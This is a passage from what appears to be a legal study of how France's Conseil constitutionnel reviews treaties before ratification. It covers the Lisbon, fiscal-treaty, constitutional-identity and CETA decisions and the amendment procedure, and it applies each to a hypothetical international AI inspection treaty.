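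Houillon adds in a footnote that an irrevocable commitment might be constitutional if it falls outside the sovereign fields. A permanent duty to publish safety tests, for example, could therefore probably pass. But a treaty that France can leave may still need a constitutional amendment, as the 1999 decision on the International Criminal Court showed.

In 1998 the foreign minister told a deputy that France had not ratified the UN protocol partly because it had no exit clause. According to a later ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État advised on 1 July 2004 that France would need to amend its Constitution to ratify the protocol. A 2007 amendment wrote the ban on the death penalty into the Constitution. Badinter notes that Parliament could instead have named the protocol in the Constitution as an exception to the rule that France can leave its treaties.

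### Lisbon: only what is new

French voters rejected the European Constitution in a referendum on 29 May 2005, and it never took effect. The Lisbon treaty, signed by the 27 member states on 13 December 2007, kept much of its content. *Projet de loi constitutionnelle modifiant le titre XV de la Constitution* (De Charette, 2008), a report to the Assemblée nationale, lists the differences. Lisbon amended the existing treaties instead of replacing them, and it dropped the word "constitution", the flag, the anthem and the express mention of the primacy of EU law.

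President Nicolas Sarkozy referred the treaty to the Conseil on the day it was signed, and the Conseil ruled a week later. The ten members who sat included Jacques Chirac, who had referred the European Constitution as President and now had a seat as a former head of state.

In *Décision n° 2007-560 DC du 20 décembre 2007* (2007), the Conseil constitutionnel first excluded from review the clauses that repeat commitments France had already made. *Droit communautaire et contrôle du juge constitutionnel* (2008), a commentary on the decision, traces this limit to the rule that states must keep their agreements. The Conseil had reasoned the same way about Maastricht. In 2007 the limit led it to compare the new text with the old treaties, sometimes within a single article. For example, the EU already had some powers over cooperation between criminal courts, so the new article on that subject needed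 a constitutional amendment only for the powers that went further.

This exemption covers only treaties that bind France. The European Constitution never bound France, so the Conseil examined the clauses that Lisbon had copied from it, referring back for most of them to the reasons it gave in 2004.

An AI inspection treaty probably could not use the exemption by copying an access clause from a treaty that France has already ratified. The Conseil exempts clauses that repeat an existing commitment, and a promise to open data centres to inspectors is a different commitment from a promise to open chemical plants, even if the wording is the same. The copied wording might still help the government argue that such access is not unusual.

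The Conseil then found four kinds of conflict in the powers that Lisbon gave to the EU.

**New powers under majority law-making.** The treaty placed most subjects under the "ordinary legislative procedure", the new name for codecision. Under it, only the Commission can propose a law, and the Council of ministers, voting by qualified majority, adopts it jointly with the European Parliament. France had to amend its constitution wherever the treaty both gave the EU a new power inherent in national sovereignty and placed that power under this procedure. The Conseil listed border checks, the fight against terrorism and human trafficking, and cooperation between courts in civil and criminal cases.

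The wording joins the two conditions, so the Conseil did not say how it would treat a new sovereign power that the Council of ministers could use only by unanimous vote. By analogy with visas in 1992, such a power might well pass review. An AI agency that could write binding inspection rules by majority vote would be close to the cases on the list, while one whose rules required French agreement would not.

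Article 86 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as amended by Lisbon, allowed the Council of ministers to create a European Public Prosecutor's Office to prosecute crimes against the EU's financial interests, such as budget fraud. The office would bring these cases in French courts, where until then only French prosecutors had acted for the public. The Council needed a unanimous vote to create the office, but the treaty also provided a procedure for creating it if the vote was not unanimous.

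The Conseil gave one reason for requiring an amendment, the "scope" (*portée*) of such a clause for the exercise of national sovereignty. It did not weigh the narrow class of offences the office would deal with, or the fact that French judges would still decide the cases. It had taken the same view in 2004. The requirement of a unanimous vote did not remove the need for an amendment, presumably because France could have vetoed only the office's creation and would have had no control over individual prosecutions afterwards. The office opened in 2021, and France takes part in it.

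The closest equivalent in an AI inspection treaty would be an agency with the right to prosecute a developer in a French court. Under the 2007 reasoning, creating such an agency would require a constitutional amendment, even if it dealt only with AI offences. An agency that handed its evidence to a French prosecutor, who then decided whether to act, would avoid that objection. The Lisbon decision does not affect the 1999 question of whether the agency could gather the evidence in France by itself.

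**Changed decision rules.** The EU already had some powers in sovereign fields, and Lisbon changed how it would use them. The Conseil identified three changes that require an amendment:

- **Loss of the veto.** If qualified majority replaces unanimity in the Council of ministers, France loses all power to oppose a measure. Lisbon did this for the tasks of Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for cooperation between police forces and between prosecutors, and for some foreign policy decisions.
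- **A deciding role for the European Parliament.** The Conseil objected because this Parliament "is not the emanation of national sovereignty". Measures on the use of the euro failed for this reason, as did a clause that lengthened the list of international agreements needing the Parliament's approval.
- **Loss of the right of initiative.** Under the earlier treaties, each state could propose measures on police and criminal justice by itself. Lisbon required a quarter of the states to act together.

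The objection to the European Parliament's role is the most surprising of the three, because in 1997 the Conseil had refused Yves Guéna's proposal to condemn codecision as such. In 2004 it adopted a narrower form of his position, limited to sovereign fields. The Conseil counts a veto given to another institution as a loss for France even where France keeps its own veto, because France can no longer get a measure adopted if the Parliament refuses.

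An AI agency might have an assembly of parliamentarians or independent experts alongside its board of governments. The same objection would probably apply if that assembly could decide matters in a sovereign field, but an advisory role would be safe. The point about initiative could also matter if the treaty at first let France demand an inspection abroad by itself and a later revision required five states to ask together. France would lose a power of its own, and the revision would need a constitutional amendment if the Conseil treated inspections as a sovereign matter.

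A switch clause, known as a *passerelle* (footbridge), lets the members of an organisation move later from unanimity to majority voting without a new treaty. Lisbon had several. The Council of ministers or the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, could vote unanimously to introduce majority voting in parts of foreign policy, criminal law and family law.

As with Amsterdam ten years earlier, France had a veto over the switch, but the Conseil still required a constitutional amendment. It explained in paragraph 23 that the switch, when made, would need "no act of national ratification or approval" that would allow constitutional review under Article 54 or Article 61.

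### Article 48: approval and silence

The Conseil's requirements are clearest in its review of Lisbon's general rules for revising the EU treaties. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union contains two simplified procedures, neither of which needs a full treaty conference. The Conseil accepted the one in paragraph 6 and rejected the one in paragraph 7.

Under Article 48(6), the European Council can unanimously rewrite all or part of the treaty rules on the EU's internal policies, but its decision takes effect only once the member states have approved it "in accordance with their respective constitutional requirements". In France, approval requires a statute under Article 53 of the Constitution, and parliamentarians can refer that statute to the Conseil. Article 48(7) is a general switch clause, under which the European Council can decide unanimously to replace unanimity with majority voting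 in a given field, except defence, or to replace a special legislative procedure with the ordinary one. The only national safeguard here is that any national parliament can block the change by objecting within six months.

| | Article 48(6) | Article 48(7) |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | The treaty rules on internal policies | The voting rule or legislative procedure |
| Vote in the European Council | Unanimous | Unanimous |
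| Role of the French Parliament | Must approve by statute | May object within six months |
| If Parliament does nothing | The change cannot take effect | The change goes ahead |
| Chance for the Conseil to review it | Yes | No |
| Result in 2007 | No amendment needed | Amendment needed |

Although Article 48(6) allows wider changes, a French Parliament that stays silent under Article 48(7) passes no statute, so sixty deputies have nothing to refer to the Conseil constitutionnel. In 2004, when it reviewed the same two clauses in the European Constitution, the Conseil had noted Parliament's right to object and found it insufficient, even though a Parliament with doubts could seemingly protect France just as well by using it.

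Pellet had criticised this reasoning in the Amsterdam decision because it protects the Conseil's own role more than Parliament's. The criticism is weaker here because under Article 48(7) a government with a secure majority could let six months pass without a debate, whereas under Article 48(6) it must defend the change in public and win a vote.

On 25 March 2011 the European Council used the procedure that had passed the Conseil's review to add a short paragraph to the treaties, so that the euro states could create a permanent rescue fund. The French Parliament approved the change by statute on 7 March 2012, and France did not have to amend its Constitution.

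An AI inspection treaty will need amending as the technology changes. Article 48(6) is the model for amendments that would remove a French veto or give inspectors new powers. A procedure under which amendments apply unless a state objects within a set time resembles Article 48(7). The Conseil would probably accept such a procedure for technical thresholds, because its objection to Article 48(7) concerns only sovereign matters, but not for rules on who may enter a building.

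The Conseil also required an amendment because Lisbon gave national parliaments new rights, and the French Constitution had no procedure by which the Assemblée nationale and the Sénat could use them. These included the rights to block a switch under Article 48(7), to object to a change in family law and to complain that a proposed EU law dealt with matters better left to the states. This reason for an amendment had nothing to do with France losing power. If negotiators of an AI inspection treaty tried to reassure the French Parliament by giving it a direct right to object to an inspection programme, that right might itself require an amendment.

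The Conseil found no conflict in the rest of the treaty. According to de Charette's summary, this included a new duty to assist any member state that suffers armed aggression. The Conseil did not comment on that duty, but it did object to a change in who may propose laws on police cooperation. Once again, it focused less on how much France promised than on who would decide. France amended its constitution in February 2008 to make the changes the decision required.

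### 2012: a strict rule without a transfer

During the debt crisis after 2010, Germany and other euro states wanted tighter limits on public deficits. The United Kingdom refused to take part in a new EU treaty, so 25 of the 27 member states signed a separate one, the Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance ("the fiscal treaty"), on 2 March 2012. President François Hollande referred it to the Conseil in July. On 9 August, the Conseil ruled in decision 2012-653 DC, *Traité sur la stabilité, la coordination et la gouvernance* (2012), that on one condition France could ratify the treaty without amending the Constitution.

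The treaty's central rule limits a state's structural deficit (its deficit adjusted for the economic cycle and one-off measures) to 0.5% of its gross domestic product. A state with low debt may go up to 1%. If a state misses the target by a wide margin, a "correction mechanism" must start automatically, and the state must correct the deviation within a set period.

Although the budget is one of a parliament's central powers, the Conseil found that the rule did not affect the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty, any more than France's earlier promises of budgetary discipline had. It held in paragraph 16 that the rule tightened commitments France already had. EU regulations had set the target at 1%, and the 3% limit on the overall deficit dated from Maastricht. The rule neither transferred powers over economic or budgetary policy nor authorised such a transfer.

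The Conseil accepts that a state can bind itself to a strict result, as with the Maastricht ban on overdrafts, as long as its own institutions decide how to reach it. This test does not measure how much a commitment constrains Parliament in practice. A permanent deficit ceiling arguably constrains it more than many of the transfers that the Conseil has rejected, because France has to draw up a budget every year but may never lose a vote on cooperation in family law.

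The condition concerned how France would put the rule into its own law. Article 3(2) of the treaty let states either use provisions "of binding force and permanent character, preferably constitutional", or guarantee respect for the rule in some other way throughout the budget process.

The Conseil held that the first option would need a constitutional amendment. A permanent rule of French law standing above each year's budget would limit the powers the Constitution gives the government and Parliament, and conflict with the principle that Parliament votes the budget annually. The other option needed only an organic law, a type of statute that sets out how parts of the Constitution work. This law could require multi-year plans to include the deficit target and a path towards it, but a budget that departed from them would still be valid.

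The treaty would still bind Parliament, since it ranks above statutes. But as the Conseil constitutionnel explains in its commentary, a budget that broke the limit would breach France's European obligations, not its Constitution.

That second option was added during drafting. According to the commentary, the version of 4 January 2012 required national rules "of a constitutional or equivalent nature", and the alternative appeared in the version of 19 January, after several states had resisted. The addition spared France a constitutional amendment. Negotiators of an AI inspection treaty could do something similar by requiring each party to ensure that inspections take place and letting it choose between national inspectors, joint teams and international ones.

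The Conseil's reading of those words is open to question. The second option requires each state to guarantee "full respect" and "strict observance" of the rule, and it is not obvious that such a guarantee need not be binding. The commentary defends the reading on the basis of the sentence's grammar and the history of the negotiations, and argues that the second option would be pointless if it meant the same as the first. That argument is reasonable, but other parties were not obliged to agree with it.

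The result also comes close to approving a treaty on condition that France reads it in a certain way, which the Conseil says it never does. According to the commentary, the Conseil did not do so here, because the treaty itself offered two routes and the Conseil merely identified the one that was compatible with the Constitution as it stood. The distinction holds as long as the choice is written into the treaty. A government could not obtain the same result from a clause that allowed only one kind of inspection.

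Several smaller findings would help the drafters of an AI inspection treaty:

- **Reporting.** States had to tell the EU in advance about their plans to issue debt. The Conseil accepted this as merely a duty to provide information. A duty to report large training runs or purchases of chips looks similar, although companies could raise separate objections about trade secrets.
- **National verifiers.** Each state had to have independent institutions that check whether it follows the rule. The Conseil held that nothing in the Constitution prevents this. An independent French body could therefore check compliance with limits on AI, under standards that the treaty sets.
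- **Automatic consequences.** The correction mechanism passed because the treaty left each state to decide how it would start and what measures would follow. The commentary warns that automatic spending cuts or tax rises, without a decision by Parliament, could have been a problem. By analogy, a treaty could oblige France to act when a developer exceeds the limit, but a clause that shut down the data centre with no French decision would be much riskier.

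The fiscal treaty also allowed the EU's Court of Justice to rule on whether a state had properly put the deficit rule into its law, and to impose financial penalties if the state ignored the ruling. The Conseil accepted this, but only because France could comply without changing its Constitution. According to the commentary, the clause would have infringed the essential conditions if the Court had been able to judge whether a French constitutional amendment was adequate. So an international court could probably judge whether France's statute on AI inspections complied with the treaty, provided the treaty did not also specify what France must put in its Constitution.

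## Since 2006: the constitutional identity reservation and the Canada trade agreement

Under Article 54, the Conseil can hold up France's ratification of a treaty. It has no such control over the law that EU institutions make under treaties France has already ratified. The constitutional identity reservation, which protects certain French principles against EU law, partly fills this gap. The Conseil developed the reservation in cases about French statutes and first applied it to a treaty in 2017, when it reviewed the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

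### A copyright statute

Many EU laws are directives, which set a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation. Parliamentarians can refer a French statute that implements a directive to the Conseil under Article 61. But if the Conseil struck the statute down, France would be in breach of EU law. In 2004 the Conseil therefore ruled that Article 88-1, under which France takes part in the Union, makes implementing directives a constitutional requirement. France could refuse only because of "an express contrary provision of the Constitution", as the editorial *Constitutional identity and the European Courts* translates it. This wording seemed to protect any clause in the Constitution, however minor, but perhaps none of the principles that the Conseil had itself derived from the texts.

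The Conseil replaced its 2004 test two years later. On 7 July 2006, opposition deputies referred to it a statute implementing a 2001 directive on copyright. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2006-540 DC* (2006), of 27 July, held that implementing a directive cannot go against a rule or principle inherent in France's constitutional identity, unless the *constituant* (whoever has the power to amend the Constitution) has consented.

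One of the deputies' complaints shows what this approach leaves unreviewed. The statute let people rely on exceptions to copyright, such as private copying, only if their use did not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work or unjustifiably harm the author. The deputies objected that these conditions were too vague, since anyone who misjudged them risked prosecution. The Conseil had checked in 1999 whether the Rome Statute defined its crimes precisely enough, but in 2006 it refused to examine the deputies' similar complaint because the directive itself imposed the conditions in precise and unconditional terms and contradicted no principle of constitutional identity. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's summary, *Decision No. 2006-540 DC. of July 27, 2006, France* (2006), the Conseil did strike down parts of four other articles.

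When a directive leaves Parliament a choice, the Conseil reviews that choice as usual. If the directive leaves none, the Conseil reviews the French statute implementing it only when constitutional identity is at stake. Even then, it can strike down only the statute, and the directive stays in force. The constitutional identity reservation does not apply to treaties that France concludes outside the EU, so an AI inspection treaty negotiated at the United Nations, for example, would face the full essential-conditions test.

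### What consent means

The words "unless the *constituant* has consented" mean that an amendment can override any principle the reservation protects. If France wants to accept an EU rule that conflicts with its constitutional identity, it can amend the Constitution to allow the rule, which removes the objection. The right of other EU citizens to vote in municipal elections is a roughly similar case. It contradicted Article 3 in 1992, but France amended the Constitution to allow it, so nobody could now plausibly use Article 3 against a directive on the subject.

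The Conseil has not explained how specific the consent must be. The consent presumably has to concern the particular principle, because France already consents to take part in the Union in Article 88-1, and the reservation would protect nothing if such a general consent were enough.

Xavier Magnon is uneasy about the power this gives to those who amend the Constitution. In a commentary on the Canada decision in *Jurisprudence du Conseil constitutionnel* (Magnon, Disperati and colleagues, 2018), he points out that if a treaty touches the core of sovereignty, the remedy is an amendment that authorises France to give up part of that core. He calls this permitting the unthinkable. He is writing about the essential conditions, but his point applies equally to constitutional identity. Vedel's argument that the amending power has the last word is a fair answer.

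### Two passengers and the first principle

The Conseil introduced the constitutional identity reservation in 2006 but did not name a principle it protects until 15 October 2021, in a dispute over two airline passengers.

The Schengen convention obliges states to make airlines take back travellers whom the border authorities refuse to admit. A 2001 directive, which France had proposed, filled in the details, and French law fined airlines up to €30,000 for failing to comply. The interior minister fined Air France in two cases. In both, the airline had issued a ticket and boarded the passenger, but the passenger refused to cooperate and the captain used his legal power to remove them from the plane. Courts in Paris reduced the fines. Air France appealed to the Conseil d'État and raised a *question prioritaire de constitutionnalité* (QPC), a procedure that lets a party to a lawsuit challenge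 a statute already in force. The Conseil d'État sent the question to the Conseil constitutionnel in July 2021.

Air France argued that the statute in effect required it to use force on people who resisted removal. Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration says a "public force" exists for the benefit of all, not for the private use of those who wield it. The Conseil had already derived from this article a ban on handing police powers to private persons. The airline also objected that it had to hold people against their will, pay for the behaviour of others and bear the whole cost.

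In *Décision n° 2021-940 QPC* (2021), the Conseil constitutionnel found that the statute merely did what the directive required. It could therefore examine only complaints based on a rule that counts as inherent in France's constitutional identity because it has "no equivalent protection in EU law". According to the Conseil's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-940 QPC du 15 octobre 2021* (2021), this was the first time it had stated a criterion for identifying such rules.

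Most of Air France's case failed at this stage. EU law also protects the right to personal security, the principle that people answer only for their own acts, and equality in sharing public costs, so the Conseil did not examine the claims based on them. It did examine the Article 12 claim, because no European rule prevents a state from delegating police powers to private persons, and so no other court could have reviewed the delegation on that ground. The Conseil held that the state may not delegate to private persons the "general administrative police" powers inherent in the exercise of public force, and that this ban is part of France's constitutional identity.

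Air France still lost, because only the border authorities decide to send a traveller back, and the airline just takes charge of the person and provides transport. The Conseil held that the statute does not oblige the airline to guard or restrain anyone, since only the police may do that. It also held that the statute leaves the captain free to remove a dangerous passenger. This reading did help the airline, because the state could hardly fine it afterwards for failing to use force.

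Older rulings under Article 12, reviewed in the commentary, limit the police work that private companies may do. In 2011 the Conseil struck down provisions that let companies run street cameras and watch the footage on behalf of public authorities. In 2003 it accepted contracts for transporting detained foreigners because the state remained responsible for guarding them on the way. It has let private guards help with searches at the edge of a security zone if police officers control them continuously, and patrol the street only in the immediate surroundings of the property they protect. A company may assist the police, but it may not decide, coerce or watch the public at large. The ban would matter if a treaty left AI inspections to private auditors.

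The word "general" is puzzling because French administrative lawyers normally class immigration control as "special police", meaning powers over one subject, and use "general police" for the power to keep public order as a whole. Renaudie (2022), in *Ce 'général' qui n'en est pas un*, suggests that the Conseil used the word to mean police tasks inherent in the state's sovereignty. He finds this clumsy and sees it as an unacknowledged return to the idea that some tasks belong to the state by nature. If he is right, the principle rests on the same notion as the essential conditions, and an inspection under a special law on AI could fall within the principle too.

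### What the Conseil has refused

The Conseil has turned down more principles than it has accepted. In 2004 it set aside complaints about freedom of expression and privacy. In 2018, in a case on the statute implementing the EU directive on trade secrets, it turned down equality before the law, freedom of enterprise and freedom of expression. It did not decide on two others, the participation of workers in running their companies and an article of the Environment Charter, because the statute respected both. According to the commentary, the Conseil turned down each principle because EU law also protected it.

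Also in 2018, the Conseil extended this approach from statutes that implement directives to statutes that adapt French law to EU regulations, which bind directly. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so a developer who objected to a French statute that only carried out the Act could not get the Conseil to rule on whether the statute violated freedom of enterprise, and would have to go to the ordinary courts or the EU's court.

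The ban on delegating police powers still appears to be the only principle of constitutional identity that the Conseil constitutionnel has recognised. The Conseil d'État has gone further, though under another name.

### Phone records and soldiers' hours

The Conseil d'État reviews government decrees, and since 2007 it has used a similar method for those that implement EU directives. The commentary on *Air France* cites the Conseil d'État's *French Data Network* judgment of 21 April 2021 as part of this line of case law. Digital rights groups and internet providers had challenged decrees that made telecoms companies keep connection data on all their customers for a year. In October 2020, answering questions from the Conseil d'État, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that such blanket retention was allowed only in response to a serious threat to national security, and only for limited periods.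 The French government wanted the Conseil d'État to disregard this ruling, arguing that the EU's court had exceeded its powers.

The Conseil d'État refused to judge the EU's court in that way. But it held that it would set aside a rule of EU law, as the EU's court interprets it, if applying the rule would deprive a French constitutional requirement of effective protection and EU law gave no equivalent protection. These requirements included protecting the nation's fundamental interests and fighting terrorism. The Conseil d'État then found that it did not need to set aside EU law in this case. It held that the threat to France justified blanket data retention for national security, provided the government reassessed the threat regularly, and that investigators of serious crime could have operators preserve data already retained for national security. The French system remained largely intact,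 and the Conseil d'État did not formally defy the EU's court.

In December 2021 it applied the method to the working hours of gendarmes, who are police officers with military status. It treated the state's free use of its armed forces as another requirement without an equivalent in EU law. Again it did not have to set EU law aside, because the gendarmes' schedules already complied.

This method requires only that a principle lack equivalent protection in EU law, not that it be part of France's identity, and the Conseil d'État has counted security and defence among such principles. If an EU regulation let EU inspectors into French data centres, and the French defence ministry ran its own models in one of them, the ministry's lawyers would probably find these two judgments more useful than the Air France decision.

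### Canada: a treaty with two kinds of clause

On 30 October 2016 the EU and its member states signed the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada. The case note *Prêt-à-ratifier* (2017) explains that in a "mixed agreement" like CETA, the EU and its member states together form one side. Magnon points out that the Conseil could review CETA only because France had to ratify it. When the EU concludes an agreement alone, France has nothing to ratify and Article 54 does not apply.

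More than a hundred deputies, mostly from the left, referred the agreement to the Conseil constitutionnel in February and March 2017. Referrals of European treaties had usually come from the President, who asks whether a treaty is compatible with the Constitution without arguing either way. These deputies set out their objections, and the Conseil largely confined its review to them. Two of the nine members who sat had referred European texts themselves, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in 1976 and Lionel Jospin in 1997. The Conseil found no conflict with the Constitution in its *Décision n° 2017-749 DC*, published on 31 July 2017.

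The decision's lasting contribution is the two standards of review set out in paragraphs 12 to 14. Some of CETA's clauses concern powers that belong to the EU alone, such as setting customs duties. France handed over these powers in earlier treaties, so the Conseil checks only that the clauses do not call into question a rule or principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. If the clauses pass this check, only the EU's court may review whether the agreement complies with EU law. The other clauses concern powers that the EU shares with its members or that the members have kept. The Conseil applies the full test from its earlier decisions to these clauses, including whether they affect the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

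This goes further than the exemption the Conseil used for Lisbon, which covered clauses that repeat a commitment France has already made. CETA's clauses on customs duties were new, but France had earlier accepted that the EU could agree to such clauses.

The Conseil sorted the clauses by relying on an opinion the EU's court gave in May 2017 on a trade agreement with Singapore. The Conseil concluded that the EU did not have exclusive power over non-direct investment or the tribunal for disputes between investors and states. Nor did the EU have exclusive power over the chapters on institutions, regulatory cooperation, disputes and final provisions, as far as they touched shared powers. Magnon observes that the EU's court took 305 points to sort clauses this way, while the Conseil did it in one paragraph without giving reasons.

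If the EU and its members signed an AI inspection treaty together, the Conseil's review could depend on which provisions fall under the EU's exclusive powers. Rules on trade in chips probably would. Inspections that touch national security would probably stay with the states, because Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each of them. Inspections of commercial developers are harder to place, since the EU already regulates those companies under the AI Act. If the EU's court held that only the EU could agree to such inspections, the Conseil would presumably no longer ask whether they affect the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty, and it might never raise its 1999 objection to foreign investigators working alone.

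### Why the investment tribunal passed

Under CETA, a Canadian investor who claims that France has broken the agreement's investment rules can take the case to a special tribunal instead of a French court. The tribunal has fifteen members, five from the EU, five from Canada and five from other countries, and hears cases in panels of three. A second tribunal hears appeals. The deputies argued that this system let Canadian companies avoid the French courts whenever they chose, which would affect the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

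The Conseil rejected the argument by adding up the limits on the tribunal:

- **Purpose.** CETA aims to remove barriers to trade. Its investment chapter protects investors without stopping states from controlling foreign investment.
- **Powers.** The tribunal can award only money or the return of property. It cannot annul a French decision, order a seizure or suspend the measure the investor complains about, and French law governs how anyone enforces its awards in France.
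- **Scope.** Investors can rely only on the rules against discrimination and on those that protect their investment.
- **Membership.** The EU and Canada choose equal numbers of members by mutual consent, and the EU must first agree its position with its member states.

It added that investors remain free to go to a French court, though they cannot use both routes for the same measure.

Magnon notes that the Conseil relied on a set of facts that all made this court's powers look limited, and gave no general rule for judging international courts. It could therefore weigh such facts differently in a later case. Magnon also thinks that some of these facts could not be true of a compulsory court with general jurisdiction.

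The most useful of them for an AI inspection treaty concerns the tribunal's powers. Such a treaty might set up a tribunal for disputes between developers and the state. If it could award compensation for a mishandled inspection, it would look much like CETA's, but if it could order France to allow or stop a training run, the Conseil would lose its best argument for accepting the tribunal.

The Conseil also checked the tribunal against French standards of judicial independence. The members may not take instructions from any government and must avoid conflicts of interest. They serve five-year terms, renewable once. A party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to rule on a challenge to a member. The Conseil found these safeguards sufficient. Magnon takes the decision to mean that France may not ratify a treaty that creates a court unless the court meets the constitutional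 requirements for French courts.

The deputies complained that the tribunal violated the principle of equality because only Canadian investors could use it. The Conseil answered that the difference served the public interest, because French investors gained the same protection in Canada and Canadian investors had more reason to invest in France. Magnon considered the complaint close to absurd, since every treaty gives rights to the nationals of its parties.

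The deputies argued as well that the tribunal encroached on the powers of the EU's own court. The Conseil would not consider this, because under Article 54 it does not compare one treaty with another. (In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017), the official English translation, the word "not" is missing from this passage, which reverses its meaning.)

### The joint committee and the right to regulate

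CETA sets up a joint committee of EU and Canadian representatives. Its decisions bind both sides, its interpretations bind the investment tribunal, and it can amend most of the agreement's protocols and annexes. The deputies said that this committee, together with Canada's role in discussing new regulations, took law-making power away from France.

The Conseil noted that any ratified treaty limits what Parliament may do, and asked whether CETA's limits went so far as to affect the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. It found that they did not, because the parties had reaffirmed their right to regulate in areas such as health and the environment, and because cooperation on regulation was voluntary, so France could refuse it or end it at any time.

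The Conseil found the committee constitutional because it can act only by mutual consent. A declaration attached to CETA requires all member states to agree to the EU's position on any decision that concerns their powers, so France can veto such decisions. The Conseil also mentioned that the committee cannot amend the annexes on expropriation and public debt. Magnon is baffled that the Conseil was otherwise so little concerned by the committee's power to amend annexes, since this is a considerable power.

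His surprise is understandable, because for Amsterdam and Lisbon the Conseil did not consider a French veto enough when a change needed no French ratification, and CETA's committee can also change the annexes without it. The subject matter probably explains the different result. The earlier objections concerned sovereign fields, whereas the Conseil stated, when dealing with another part of CETA, that the agreement does not touch any field inherent in national sovereignty. This precedent would help a board that updated the technical annexes of an AI inspection treaty only if the Conseil also saw those annexes as outside the sovereign fields, which is more likely for a list of chips to count than for a list of premises to search.

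### Leaving the agreement, and starting early

Either side can end CETA with 180 days' notice, but the investment chapter continues to protect existing investments for another twenty years. The deputies claimed that this bound France irrevocably.

The Conseil applied its 2005 rule on irrevocable commitments and found that CETA did not break it, because the agreement had an exit clause and did not affect a sovereign field. It did not comment on the obligations that continue for twenty years after exit. Because the Conseil gave both reasons together, it is unclear whether it would accept such a long period in a security treaty. CETA therefore offers only limited support to drafters of an AI inspection treaty who want inspections to continue for years after a state leaves.

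Magnon doubts that the 2005 rule makes much sense. He argues that international law lets states leave almost any treaty, because general rules on withdrawal apply when the text is silent. He adds that if France amended its Constitution to accept an irrevocable treaty, the amendment could block a withdrawal that international law would allow. The UN Human Rights Committee's reading of the protocol at issue in the 2005 case counts against his first argument.

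CETA could also apply provisionally before all the member states had ratified it. The Conseil accepted this because provisional application covered only clauses within the EU's exclusive powers, and because the EU had declared that provisional application would end if a constitutional court's decision definitively prevented a state from ratifying. Magnon pointed out that the Conseil tested these clauses against the essential conditions, although by its own method it should have checked only constitutional identity.

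Finally, the deputies complained that CETA did not mention the precautionary principle, which France's Environment Charter makes binding on public authorities. The Conseil agreed to check the treaty against the principle, but held that omitting it is not a breach and that other clauses gave enough protection. Magnon has doubts about the second holding, because most of those clauses concern the environment in general. The case shows that deputies can challenge a treaty under Article 54 for what it leaves out.

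The Conseil's approval did not lead to ratification. The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du mercredi 17 juillet 2019* (2019) records the start of the debate on the ratification bill. The Assemblée passed the bill later that month, but the Sénat voted against it in March 2024. CETA appears to be the last treaty on which the Conseil has ruled under Article 54. The members reviewing an AI inspection treaty would therefore have little or no experience of such cases, and the CETA decision would be the Conseil's latest statement of its method.

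### A limit on EU law, or a symbol?

Jacquelot (2023) takes the strong view of constitutional identity, arguing that it limits the primacy of EU law and gives courts a basis for neutralising incompatible supranational rules domestically. She cites a 2014 ruling in which the German constitutional court listed France among many states with protections of this kind, apparently to show that these protections form a common shield.

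Magnon thinks the 2017 CETA decision could be a large step in that direction. Until then, the reservation had applied to statutes that implement directives. In the CETA decision, the Conseil applied it to the EU's use of powers that France had given it in treaties already in force, although the Conseil otherwise refuses to reopen such treaties. Taken to its conclusion, this would make constitutional identity a general limit on EU law in all its forms. If a conflict arose under Article 54, the Conseil could not ask the EU's court for an interpretation that might resolve it, although it can do so in a QPC.

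In February 2022, in a Romanian case, the EU's court limited how national constitutional courts may invoke constitutional identity. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2022) of a law committee hearing records a questioner who called the exchanges between the courts rather rough and asked whether the Conseil should assert France's constitutional identity on matters that affect the nation's future.

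The results so far favour the sceptics, since the reservation does not appear to have stopped any statute or treaty in twenty years. In CETA the Conseil dealt with it in half a sentence, holding that the clauses within the EU's exclusive powers passed the full test and so "all the more" respected constitutional identity. Cadilhac and Rapoport (2018), in *In Between Seats*, conclude that the Conseil has very little room for manoeuvre on mixed agreements. When the Conseil finally recognised a first principle under the reservation, Carpentier remarked in *D'une décision Société Air France l'autre* that France now had its "principle inherent in its constitutional identity". The decision could arouse mixed feelings, according to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire.

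The 2021 criterion makes a longer list unlikely because it excludes any principle France shares with its neighbours, however fundamental. It covers a rule about private security guards but not protection against arbitrary detention. The Conseil defends this as a division of labour in which other courts can enforce the rights that EU law protects, and the Conseil steps in only where no other court could. This is a sensible way to share out cases, but it has little to do with identity in the ordinary sense.

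The reservation looks like a real power that the Conseil has had no occasion to use. It would probably take an unusual EU measure, such as one that gave companies powers of arrest, to trigger it. So far its practical effect on treaties has been to make review lighter. In 2017 the Conseil said for the first time that part of a new treaty could escape the essential-conditions test because the EU alone had power over the subject. It checks such parts only against the principles of France's constitutional identity, and only one such principle is known. Deputies who wanted to stop an AI inspection treaty signed jointly with the EU would therefore gain little by appealing to constitutional identity. They would do better to argue that inspections fall within the member states' powers, because if the Conseil agreed, it would have to apply the full test.

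## 1992 to 2026: amending the Constitution to allow ratification

Since 1992, the Conseil has found that seven treaties conflict with the Constitution, and France has amended the Constitution under Article 89 for six of them. The quickest amendment took less than seven weeks. The seventh treaty, the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, has been pending since 1999.

### What Article 89 requires

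The President, at the Prime Minister's request, or members of Parliament can propose an amendment. The Assemblée nationale and the Sénat must then pass identical text. When the two houses disagree on an ordinary statute, the government can give the Assemblée the last word. It can't do this with an amendment, so the Sénat has a veto.

The text then goes to a referendum. If the government proposed it, the President can submit it to Congress instead, where it needs three fifths of the votes cast. The only referendum under Article 89 so far was in 2000, when voters shortened the President's term from seven years to five. Every amendment made for a treaty went through Congress.

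Abstentions don't count as votes cast. When every seat is filled, Congress has 925 members, so an amendment needs 555 votes if no one abstains. If 150 members abstain, it needs only 465. A party that dislikes a treaty but doesn't want to be the one that blocks it can therefore let the amendment through by abstaining.

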